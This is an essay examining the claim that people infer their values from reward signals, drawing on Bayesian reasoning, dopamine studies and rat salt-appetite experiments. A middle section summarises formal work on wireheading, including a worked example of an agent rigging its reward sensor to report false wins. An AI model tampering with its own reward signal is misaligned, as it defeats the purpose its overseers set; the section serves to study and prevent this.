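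The reader found three possible claims in the essay: that a description matches something physical, that it matches something in some world or other, or that it merely helps to predict what one will sense next. Compression directly supports the third. The second is easy to satisfy, since nearly any consistent story matches the world it describes. Phlogiston, for example, matches a world in which burning things give it off. The reader wondered whether the second claim also covered a universe that he had just made up, barely remembered and kept changing his mind about.

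Pascal Stroeing objects in a doctoral dissertation that Dennett rescues realism only by letting human interests create the reality. This is too harsh as a criticism of the basic criterion because, as Gładziejewski notes, observers don't decide whether a program describes some data accurately. Interests matter when people choose between patterns, for instance by preferring Jones's easy rule to Brown's accurate one. Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction, because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

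### Temperature and the number of screens

The person who defended Wentworth and Lorell's essay with the example of a gas restated the three senses as tests. A thing is real in the physical sense if perfect knowledge of the physical world would remove all uncertainty about it. It is real in the wider sense if perfect knowledge of some world, perhaps an imaginary one, would remove that uncertainty. In the third case, some uncertainty would remain no matter what anyone observed.

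The restatement changes the last sense. The height of a tower helps us predict what we will see, so it is real in all three of the reader's senses. But it falls outside the defender's third category, where some uncertainty has to remain, because we could settle the height by measuring it.

Temperature fails the defender's physical test because knowing every particle's velocity still leaves the temperature slightly uncertain, by less than two billionths of a degree for a litre of air at room temperature. This uncertainty exists only if we define temperature as a setting of the process that generates the velocities, so that the velocities are only evidence of it. If we instead define it by the average energy of the particles actually present, their velocities determine it exactly.

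Ana's values could likewise be the valuation that best summarises the rewards she has had, or an underlying setting that could have produced different rewards. Wentworth and Lorell's phrase "as generated by some consistent valuation" fits both readings. She could be wrong about her values on either reading, since she might summarise her own rewards badly.

The defender claimed only that we can interpret latent variables as facts about a fictional world. The stronger claim, that they are all fictional, would make most of the quantities in science as fictional as Harry Potter. Another exchange under the essay suggests that we don't have to interpret them as fictional. A reader asked about the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped figure that a small set of equations traces out. The reply was that it is a thing, as Harry Potter is, but that unlike him it represents some real systems, probably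 including simple electrical circuits that people have built. So something besides compression must separate fictional things from the others.

Ladyman offers a plausible candidate in *Patterns All The Way Up*. He thinks scientists accept a thing as real when it shows up through several independent kinds of measurement. Some of the last doubters accepted atoms when quite different methods gave matching estimates of how many there are in a given amount of matter. He contrasts this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Small clusters of lit cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid, and Dennett uses them as examples of real patterns. But gliders can be detected only by looking at the cells, whereas temperature can be detected in many different settings.

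By this standard the squirgle is like a glider, because it appears only on one television. Harry Potter appears in both books and films, but the filmmakers had read the books, so the agreement between them is not independent evidence that the boy exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that people can see their values only through reward signals. This reliance on a single source explains why they class values with Harry Potter better than any remaining uncertainty does.

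They may be wrong about the single screen. If a valuation worked out from Ana's rewards also predicted how hard she would work for a quiet weekend, or what she would grieve over losing, it would start to look more like temperature. But her efforts and grief might agree with her rewards only because she learned from those rewards what to work for and what to miss. Her efforts and grief would then be no more independent of the rewards than the films are of the books.

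## How reward could count as evidence about values

The comparison with Harry Potter depends on Wentworth and Lorell's earlier claim that people learn about their values from reward. Their *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that the brain treats reward as evidence about values, much as it treats a wet pavement as evidence of rain.

### Adapting and learning about

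Suppose that a mouse hears a sound and then finds some cheese. After enough repetitions, it runs to the feeder as soon as it hears the sound. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a method called temporal-difference learning that can produce this kind of behaviour. The learner stores a number V for each situation, which is its estimate of the reward still to come, and corrects it by a fraction of the error

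δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward just received. If the cheese counts as a reward of 1, the fraction is one tenth, and V for the sound starts at 0, then the first piece of cheese raises V to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.271.

The mouse's behaviour has adapted to its surroundings, but in Wentworth and Lorell's terms, that alone does not count as learning *about* those surroundings. Lorell wanted to keep the word "learn" for learning about things and use "adapt" for the other process.

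The distinction is not entirely clean, because V already seems to stand for something, future reward. Whether brains store such numbers is controversial. In some models, rewarded responses become more likely without such numbers, although Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these models are not really free of values either. V can also be wrong, especially in unfamiliar situations, as the essay *Reward Function Design* points out, but the error would still be about reward. Even a mouse with a perfectly accurate V would have learned only how much reward follows the sound. Wentworth and Lorell claim that people also form beliefs about something that the reward is evidence of.

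Wentworth and Lorell reach this claim by joining two puzzles: where evidence about values could come from, given the is–ought gap, and what reward does. Reward seems to affect what people come to value, but Wentworth and Lorell say it is clearly not itself what people value. Lorell was uneasy about that sentence and suggested two more careful versions: that reward does not feed directly into the system that chooses actions, or that people don't value reward for its own sake. These claims differ, because a hedonist who plans his life carefully may not act directly on his rewards but still cares only about them. The proposal depends on the second claim, because a hedonist's rewards would be his goal and not merely evidence of it.

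Wentworth and Lorell then answer both puzzles with one claim, that the role of reward is to supply the missing evidence about values.

### A plate of ant larvae

In one example, a diner eats escamoles for the first time without knowing what they are. She enjoys the taste, and because of this reward she assigns escamoles a high value. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She imagines eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate. Someone else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so she raises the estimate again without any reward signal, by an amount that depends on how much she trusts the speaker. Later she reflects that she automatically recoils from putting insects in her mouth, so she would probably have felt disgusted whether or not she valued escamoles. She therefore reverses part of the reduction, though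 she may still feel some disgust.

The news about health shows how an ordinary fact could affect a person's beliefs about her values, but it is an odd example because it makes escamoles useful for something she already thought she valued. It leaves open whether she values them for their own sake. One reader objected more broadly that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about his values. This is fair for the taste of escamoles, which the diner didn't know beforehand. It is less convincing when the thing is already familiar, since a cook who knows exactly how a dish tastes can still be surprised by how much she minds when it comes off the menu.

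The diner's reflection depends on "explaining away". Lorell illustrates this with a wet pavement, where the water could have come from rain or from a sprinkler that runs at random times. If you learn that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think that it rained.

We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose that the diner is 70 per cent confident that she values escamoles before she hears about the ants. If she takes no account of a built-in aversion, she expects to feel disgust with probability 0.1 if she values them and 0.8 if she doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, reduces her confidence to

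0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

Now suppose she knows that a built-in aversion to insects is at work. Disgust is then very likely either way, say 0.9 if she values escamoles and 0.95 if she doesn't. Her confidence hardly moves:

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.63 / 0.915 ≈ 0.69

If she is only half sure that the aversion is at work, the answer is about 0.57, so a person can partly explain away a reaction.

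Wentworth and Lorell regard explaining away as a non-trivial prediction of their proposal. The simple temporal-difference rule does not predict it, because a bad reward lowers V by the same amount whether the food or a reflex caused it. So if people do explain away their reactions, they are doing more than adapting.

The essay reports no experiment, however, and people may override a reaction for other reasons. One reader described a sadist who enjoys hurting people but avoids it. The reader thought he valued both hurting people and making them happy, and that the second value outweighed the first. Lorell replied that he and Wentworth meant instead that if the sadist is sure his pleasure is built in, he has less reason to think he values hurting people at all. The two accounts differ on whether he gives up something he values by holding back, which is hard to tell from watching him because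 he holds back in both.

### Reward as evidence in a formal model

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent that treats reward as evidence about values. The model is meant to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. The paper's example is a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent program could ignore the game and set its sensor to report 1 every time.

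In the model, a utility function *u* gives each state of the world *s* a number for how good it is. A judge has the true utility function, but the agent doesn't know it. The agent starts with a prior C(*u*), which assigns a probability to each candidate function. When it reaches a state *s* and observes a reward *r*, it discards every candidate that gives *s* a number other than *r* and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get C(*u* | *s*, *r*).

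The agent also makes ordinary predictions. B(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* there. It chooses the action with the highest

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) · B(*r* | *s*) · C(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. In words, the agent maximises the expected utility of the outcome, and it judges utility by the beliefs it will have once it has seen the reward.

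This does not solve the problem. The agent is trying to improve the state of the world and uses reward only as evidence, but Everitt and Hutter prove that it makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser. After a reward of 1, the agent keeps only the candidate utility functions that give the state a utility of 1, so the state's expected utility is also 1, however the agent obtained the reward.

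Suppose the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game, and there are two candidate utility functions. The first has a probability of 2/3 and gives losing a utility of −1. The second has a probability of 1/3 and gives losing a utility of +1. Both give the neutral position 0. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1, the false reading eliminates the first candidate and leaves only the one that favors losing. The agent therefore assigns this plan a value of 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

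Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r*

Here C(*r* | *s*) is the total prior probability of the candidates that give *s* the number *r*. The rewards the agent expects to observe must match the rewards its current beliefs about utility imply. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of 1/3.

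An action that passes the test leaves the agent's beliefs about utility unchanged on average, though any particular reward may change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Your decision to look shouldn't affect how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They prove that for these actions the formula reduces to

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) · C(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

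Observed reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. Losing with an accurate sensor has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires that at least one action pass the test. Everitt and Hutter also assume that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working properly, since otherwise the test could rule out honest actions. Their argument that the agent will also learn the true utility function assumes that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with it. If some candidate utility functions assign value to the sensor's reading itself, they will fit any reward the agent might observe, and an agent that gave them enough weight would still tamper with the sensor.

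Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states. An ordinary learner always chose a state with a rigged sensor, but under most settings, every action the restricted agent was allowed to take left the sensor intact. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. Part of the model is also hard to apply to people, because the judge's utility function makes the machine's beliefs about utility true or false, but no judge does this for a person's beliefs about her own values.

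### Which rewards to trust

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx 2026, talk slides) claims that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead, because it would be deliberately misleading itself. This is true only if the agent can recognise a manufactured reward as misleading. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent also treats reward as evidence, but it takes every reward reading at face value, so it has an incentive to tamper. To avoid this, an agent needs some account of which readings to trust.

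One objection to the whole proposal is that a person must know which rewards are trustworthy before she can learn about her values from them, and perhaps she can't know that until she knows what she values. One way to give Everitt and Hutter's agent a suitable prior is to find a few states in which the designer is sure that the sensor works. In their simulation, with ten candidate utility functions and seven levels of reward, two such states were enough. People aren't given any states in which their rewards are guaranteed to be accurate.

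More evidence of the same kind can drive people's conclusions about their own values further apart. Suppose that two diners are each 70 per cent confident that they value escamoles, and both feel disgusted when they eat them. One attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion and ends up 69 per cent confident, while the other does not and ends up 23 per cent confident. After a second, independent bout of disgust, they would be about 68 and 4 per cent confident.

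Similarly, a reader commented under the September essay that two people could agree about all the rewards but disagree about which were errors, and that no evidence could settle the matter. The reply was that this can happen because the two people have different priors, which must be built into their physiology somehow, and that the leftover uncertainty is normal for a latent variable. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth also accepts that at some point one has to work out "what counts as evidence about value", and he is very wary of letting social teaching count. But if priors determine which rewards count, they also determine much of what the evidence was meant to establish.

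A defender can answer that people correct misleading perceptions without having a view of the world that is guaranteed to be accurate. According to de Font-Reaulx, a manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. The diner might learn about her aversion similarly. If a plastic ant in her soup disgusts her as much as a real one, her disgust is a poor guide to food, and she can discover this without consulting her values.

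This answers part of the objection well. The plastic ant is evidence that she has an aversion, but not that the aversion is separate from her values. Perhaps she values keeping ants out of her mouth, including plastic ones. "She values good food, but a reflex interferes when she sees insects" and "she values good food without insects" could predict the same reactions and take about the same number of bits to state, so compression gives no reason to prefer either one. Although the proposal doesn't require people to know their values in advance, it needs some way to separate values from the other causes of reward, and Wentworth and Lorell haven't provided one.

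### If goals produce the rewards

Researchers also disagree about what reward is. Some treat it as the goal itself. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions under which having a goal amounts to maximising the total reward one expects to receive. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that, at least for one family of training methods, rewards need not produce an agent that pursues reward. An agent that did pursue reward would skip eating a pizza if it could get more reward that way.

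De Font-Reaulx rejects two views of what reward is in people. According to nativism, reward consists of signals that things such as high-calorie food, sex and injury trigger innately. He objects that if people pursue these signals, then science and love are only means of getting them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. According to the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that people have acquired and pursue for their own sake, such as their children's well-being. On his own view, which he calls evidentialism, innate reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximise.

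The goal-based view threatens to make Wentworth and Lorell's proposal circular. If reward is the satisfaction of a person's goals, it can give her evidence only about goals she already has. The man who pursued a goal for years and later attributed this to a social script may have felt pleased whenever he made progress. But if his pleasure came from having adopted the goal, it couldn't show that the goal was really his.

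De Font-Reaulx replies that people acquire their goals by learning, and that learning needs something to aim at. If this had to be another goal, each new goal would depend on an earlier one, and no one could acquire a first goal. He adds that sophisticated goals, such as proving Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers, play a very different role in the mind from calories, so it is odd to count both as reward in the same sense.

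The argument about learning is persuasive against the view that all rewards come from acquired goals, but most of an adult's rewards could still come from such goals. She would then have to give more weight to rewards that don't depend on her goals when judging her values, perhaps by noticing what she enjoys when she has no stake in the outcome.

According to De Font-Reaulx, an evidentialist learner's estimates converge on basic value if its model of the situation is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. They would not converge for an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal is sugar, however many meals it ate. He also does not claim that basic value corresponds to anything outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and says we could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. Evidentialism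 therefore supports Wentworth and Lorell on how people learn about values, but not on whether there is anything to learn about.

### What reward signals carry in the brain

Dopamine is the best-studied candidate for a reward signal in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a landmark 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. In its experiments, between 55 and 80 per cent of monkeys' dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one failed to arrive. When a reward was fully expected, their firing did not change. The prediction error δ in temporal-difference learning behaves almost exactly the same way. Later work suggested that the dopamine signal also causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue presented with it, but rats did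 learn about the second cue when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons.

If dopamine carries δ, the difference between actual and predicted reward, it measures how good something is only relative to what was expected. A walk alone that Ana fully expected would cause no burst of dopamine, however much she valued it. Her brain could still work out the reward by combining the signal with its prediction, but any mistake in the prediction would carry over into the evidence about her values.

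Dopamine also seems to signal more than errors in predicting reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded it in two regions of rats' brains. It tracked errors in predicting both rewards and cues that had no value for the rats. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, researchers sometimes withheld an expected reward and sometimes added an unpleasant puff of air. The animals then licked much less in anticipation of the next reward, but their dopamine responses only partly fitted the standard theory. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports an effect of reward size at 17 of 37 recording sites in monkeys.

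According to a rival theory in *The phantastic organ*, dopamine reflects confidence in a plan. An unexpected reward raises confidence, so the dopamine response looks like a reward error, but useful information that brings no reward should produce a similar response. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either greatly improve the standard theory or abandon it.

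A burst of dopamine may therefore mean that something was good, surprising or informative, and a brain that used it as evidence about values would have to distinguish the first case from the other two. This doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell, who admit that they use "reward" loosely and don't identify it with dopamine. But it means their fourth premise, about how well reward signals compress, can't be tested for now.

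Research on food gives better support to the idea that the brain uses one signal as evidence about something else. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) builds on Robinson and Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting. The gut is slow to establish how nutritious a meal was, so animals struggle to learn which choices were good. Dayan suggests that taste provides an early estimate, which the brain can cancel later. In his simulation, an agent sometimes gets a morsel of food whose benefit arrives nine steps later. It learns slowly from the benefit alone and much faster when the taste gives an accurate hint. In some experiments, animals lick one substance while a tube delivers another to their stomachs. The results suggest that taste determines their immediate liking, while the gut's slower assessment has more influence on what they eat later.

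Dayan's account has the structure that evidentialism needs, with a quick and fallible signal about a hidden quantity. Here, though, the hidden quantity is nutrition, which is a physical fact. If other rewards work the same way, they too may be evidence about physical things, contrary to the fifth premise of Wentworth and Lorell's argument. But an account of food may not extend to solitude or friendship, and what nourishes a person need not be what she values. The diner might still value escamoles for their taste even if they had no nutritional value.

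## Telling changed values from changed beliefs and from corrupted rewards

If people have beliefs about their values, as Wentworth and Lorell claim, then either the values or the beliefs should be able to change without the other. The rewards that serve as evidence about values can also mislead. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* uses the squirgle, an imaginary object on a television screen, to explain how a person could tell whether their values changed, their beliefs about those values changed, or their rewards were misleading.

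### Three changes on a screen

Suppose the squirgle turns into a different squirgle, suddenly or gradually. The screen consistently shows one object before the change and another after it, so the shortest description of the video includes two squirgles. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the squirgle itself has changed. They say values also change during ageing and pregnancy, which alter the body so that it gives different rewards over a long period.

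Suppose a viewer notices a feathery patch that she had missed. If she looked at the earlier frames again, she would find the patch there too, so only her beliefs have changed. Similarly, someone might think he values power even when gaining it harms others. When he could gain power by mistreating people, he feels much more squeamish than he expected, and he realises that he would have felt this way all along. He still values power, but not enough to mistreat people for it.

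Finally, half the screen turns blue. The viewer knows that televisions often fail like this and that squirgles have never done anything similar, so she blames the television. Wentworth and Lorell think people should treat a drug rush the same way, because drugs are well known to interfere with rewards. The diner used similar reasoning when she explained away her disgust at eating insects.

A reader restated the test more generally. A viewer's model of the video contains hidden quantities, some describing the squirgle and others the television. When a new picture doesn't fit, she adjusts whichever quantities account for it most easily. This works only if the parts of her model are mostly independent, so that she can usually account for a surprise with a few adjustments rather than a new model.

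The power example is weaker than the feathery patch example because nobody can replay the ambitious man's earlier rewards. He may never have had the chance to crush anyone before, in which case there is no earlier squeamishness to find. He can only use his present feelings to imagine his younger self in that position. "He was always squeamish" and "he became squeamish at thirty" fit his actual rewards equally well. The compression test favours the first because it needs no date, but this saves only a few bits and is weak evidence of what he was like at twenty.

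### Rats that began to seek salt

Another reader objected that the passage on ageing and pregnancy ends up equating values with rewards. The reader gave the counterexample of rats that find intense salt unpleasant until they run short of sodium, and then find it rewarding. The reader preferred to say that the rats always value homeostasis, a steady internal condition of the body.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with salt. Each time, the lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever,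 sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats had always found the salt solution disgusting, yet they approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever.

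When the rats received the salt itself later that day, they showed signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out their tongues, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally. After their sodium levels recovered, the lever partly repelled them again.

The brain's reward signals seem to reverse as well. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste caused larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

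Rats don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) contrasts this result with an older one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, whose rats learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. If a rat can be said to estimate what it values, the estimates of the rats without that experience were out of date. Byrnes sees something similar in his children, who get grumpy after missing a meal and are then shocked, at the first bite, by how much they wanted food.

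### Counting the bits for salt

A reader raised the salt case, and the reply was that compression can settle whether the rats' values changed. If a single valuation that always favours homeostasis gives the shortest description of the rewards before and after, their values stayed the same. If two valuations give a shorter description, their values changed.

We can test this on 1,000 invented rewards, half from a rat with normal sodium and half from the same rat when depleted. We count the bits for a description and for its errors, as we did with Ana's rewards. As before, a valuation takes 100 bits to state, and each reward takes another 0.469 bits where the valuation is 90 per cent accurate and a full bit where it does no better than a coin toss. The date of a switch takes about 10 bits, because it could fall in about 1,000 places. A condition such as "reverse the verdict on salt when sodium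 is low" takes, say, 20 bits.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed valuation, which fails in the second half | 100 | 234.5 + 500 | about 835 |
| Two valuations and a switch date | 100 + 100 + 10 | 469 | about 679 |
| One valuation that depends on a known bodily state | 100 + 20 | 469 | about 589 |

The valuation that depends on the rat's body wins by 90 bits, so according to the test, the rat's values did not change. (The total for the fixed valuation is slightly generous, since it leaves out the cost of marking where the failures begin.)

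Most of this advantage comes from writing the two-valuation description wastefully. The depleted rat's valuation matches the earlier one on everything except salt, so we can state it as an amendment. If the amendment takes 20 bits, the total falls to 100 + 20 + 10 + 469 = 599 bits. The remaining 10-bit advantage comes from the date, which the winning description can omit only because we assumed that whoever uses it already knows the state of the rat's body.

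The case for unchanged values becomes much stronger if the rat's sodium repeatedly falls and recovers. With 20 switches, listing the dates takes about 140 bits, while a condition tied to the body still takes 20. This agrees with how people talk about ordinary appetites. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out that food is more rewarding when we are hungry and warmth when we are cold. People don't describe these shifts as changes in their values.

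Ageing and pregnancy are harder to classify. They are bodily states too, so we could write a single valuation with a condition for each. A new mother would then have valued her children's welfare all along, on the condition that she had children. When a change happens once and never reverses, this description is about as long as one that says her values changed. The test therefore does not clearly classify the examples that Wentworth and Lorell call classic cases of changed values.

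### What the rats valued

The claim that the rats always valued homeostasis can be made exact. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define an animal's drive D by how far its sodium level H is from an ideal level, called the set point. If an action adds K units of sodium, the reward is

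r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In the simplest version, D is the distance from the set point. If the set point is 10 and the rat's level is 4, three units of sodium reduce the distance from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If the rat is already at the set point, the same three units increase the distance from 0 to 3, so the same rule makes salt bad, with a reward of −3.

In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect with a model that learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weights these values by the animal's current needs. The model's preferences can therefore shift without new learning.

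But homeostasis doesn't fit the rats' rewards perfectly. Sodium-deficient rats like lithium chloride as much as ordinary salt, probably because their taste nerves respond to both, although lithium can't replace the missing sodium. Duriez and colleagues reproduce this by making their simulated rats estimate K from taste. The reaction follows directly if the rats value salty tastes when sodium is low, but if they value homeostasis, the reward for lithium has to be an error.

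This complicates the reply about salt. Wentworth and Lorell hold that an agent's values are what its rewards depict, whatever evolution "intended". The appetite may have evolved to restore sodium, but the rewards seem to depict something more like a liking for a certain taste under certain conditions. To say that the rats really value homeostasis, we would need a reason to call the reward for lithium misleading.

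### When a reward counts as corrupted

A chemical cause can't be enough to make a reward misleading, since the rats sought salt only because researchers had injected them with drugs. Robinson and Berridge also describe salt appetite and addiction in much the same terms. The model they use takes the value an animal has learned for a cue and adds the logarithm of κ, a number representing the current state of the brain's reward circuits. When κ is 1, the logarithm is zero, so the learned value is unchanged. Salt appetite raises κ, and they suggest that addictive drugs can amplify the attraction of cues in a similar way.

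One difference is that the diuretic left the rats short of sodium, so salt met a real need. That gives a vet good reason to trust the appetite, but the reason concerns the rats' health, not their rewards. Another difference may be how far an effect spreads. A faulty television can spoil any picture, while a change in the squirgle affects only the squirgle. The rats' new attraction was specific to the salt lever, so it resembles a change in the squirgle. A pill that made everything feel flat would look more like a faulty television. But a craving for heroin is about as specific as a craving for salt, so this difference doesn't explain why we should distrust only the craving for heroin.

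Some assumption about how rewards can be faulty is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if corruption could take any form, no learning agent can reliably do well. In one of its examples, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. It may suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be the false one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that we know the typical ways rewards go wrong. A similar assumption is reasonable for televisions, because engineers can compare the picture with the signal the set received. It is less clear how anyone found out which human rewards were faulty.

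A reader offered a rival explanation of why people call some rewards corrupted. Some drug users say that the drug is awesome and that they value it, while others say that it hijacks their reward system. The reader thinks the difference depends on how users feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who like the thought say they want the drug and tend to plan how to take it again, while those who dislike the thought describe the attraction as an intrusion from outside. The reader suspects that Wentworth and Lorell mistake this dislike for a discovery about which rewards are reliable.

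The drug researcher Carl Hart is a real example of a user who endorses a drug. In remarks published by Nautilus, he calls his heroin use "as rational as my alcohol use" and lists heroin with holidays, sex and the arts as a way to maintain his work-life balance. He presumably knows more than most people about what heroin does to the brain, so ignorance is a poor explanation of why he doesn't discount its rewards. Wentworth and Lorell could say that he values a balanced life and that heroin is only a means to it. This fits his description of the drug as a tool but wouldn't cover someone who wanted the rush for its own sake.

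The same reader's example of an allergy pill separates knowledge from attitude more clearly. The pill makes someone more and more tired. At first she blames it for interfering with her work, but eventually she says that she doesn't care about her work or her New Year's resolutions and is going to bed. She knows as much about the pill as she did an hour earlier, but she now treats the wish to sleep as her own. If people discounted a reward because they knew its cause, she should still be discounting this one.

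Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. Perhaps she always valued sleep when tired, whatever made her tired, just as the rats may have always valued salt when depleted. The pill would then have changed her body rather than corrupted her rewards, and her first reaction would have been mistaken. But someone could say the same of heroin withdrawal, since the drug relieves real distress.

The reply in the comments was that the rival explanation is mostly compatible with theirs. A person's model of the world includes a model of herself, so if a drug and the thought of herself taking it produce different rewards, she can assign them different values. This fits the reader's observation but doesn't answer the criticism. If the bad feeling about taking the drug is also a reward signal, she is using one reward to dismiss another. She could equally do what Hart might encourage, and treat the rush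 as evidence that her shame is the unreliable signal.

The two explanations make different predictions. If people discount rewards because they know about faults, then learning how a drug works should make its users trust the rush less, even if they are happy to take it. If the rival explanation is right, a user who becomes ashamed of the habit should start calling it a hijacking without learning anything about the brain. The pill example supports the rival explanation, but it is only an anecdote. Even if that explanation correctly describes how people talk about their values, what they say might be wrong.

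### A work ethic absorbed in childhood

Another reader was unsure what to say about influences that shape rewards over many years. A very young child whose friends have a puritan work ethic might come to feel good about doing dutiful work. With parents who loved science, the same child might have learned to enjoy solving puzzles instead. The reader also mentioned people who move to a new community and find a few years later, for no clear reason, that they share its political opinions. Looking back, people may not know whether they endorse what happened to them.

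Under the three-way test, the child seems to have come to value dutiful work, because the rewards changed and then stayed consistent. The friends' influence is hard to dismiss as a fault, since the parents who encouraged puzzles would have influenced the child just as much. So an adult who calls her love of hard work a product of conditioning, but goes on enjoying it for decades, would be wrong to say she doesn't value it. The same goes for the man who attributes his years of striving to a social script, if he enjoyed it throughout.

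Some people will find this verdict too permissive, perhaps including Wentworth, who is wary of treating social teaching as evidence about values. The case is easier when the influence works through a false belief. If someone uses subtly bad arguments to persuade Ana that a cause is noble, and she then feels good about serving it, she can correct the belief and see whether she still feels good about serving it. There is no similar test for the work ethic, which may not depend on any belief about the facts.

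Another comment proposed that people learn in childhood to recognise which changes are legitimate. On this view, the growth of sexual desire in puberty is a "legal" transition, and heroin addiction is an "illegal" one. This matches common opinion, but if children learn the distinction, their upbringing also shapes how they draw it. The child with puritan friends might grow up to regard her love of work as legitimate and a love of idleness as a corruption.

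### Choosing new rewards

A person who has lost all her reward signals has none left to judge as reliable or unreliable. The reader who imagined such a person programming new ones also asked whether rewards she had made herself could be evidence of anything.

Part of the reply was that if she knew the loss was coming, her current values would probably give her reason to arrange to get her old rewards back. Her friends would also want her to have roughly normal rewards. By contrast, a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no particular reason to choose one set over another.

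The reader was not satisfied, and pointed out that people also use their values to shape their rewards in ordinary life, when they try to make what they value more rewarding. The reader asked whether it follows that someone could understand every part of a person's reward system and still not know everything about her values. The answer was a flat no, and it compared rewards to a messaging app's database and remembered values to a cache, which is the less stable copy.

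Some evidence supports the claim that rewards normally override remembered values. Byrnes describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food while very hungry. When they were full, they still pressed it often but seldom went on to the food. He imagines them setting off, losing interest as they get close, and turning back. They pressed the lever because of an old estimate of its value, which their current lack of appetite then overrode.

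But people often stick with the remembered value. Berridge told Vox that wanting world peace, or wanting to exercise or lose weight, is a "real" desire but not the kind of urge that the brain's dopamine system produces. A dieter who feels a strong pull towards cake and none towards a run doesn't usually conclude that she values cake more than her health. A hunger striker can resist a much stronger pull. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that they don't equate reward with dopamine, and that the thought of success may be rewarding too. They would then have to say which signals belong in the database, since some are evidence that the dieter values the cake and others that she values the run.

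The comparison also fails where the thought experiment relies on it. A messaging database is authoritative because it records what users actually sent. If the cache had garbled a message, refilling the database from it would preserve the mistake, and the sender could point this out. Suppose that Ana has always believed that she loves parties, although they have always felt bad. After losing her rewards, she trusts her memory and programs parties to feel good. Her new rewards fit a valuation that favours parties, so by the compression test, her values have changed to match a belief that used to be false, and there is no equivalent of the sender to tell her that she got it wrong.

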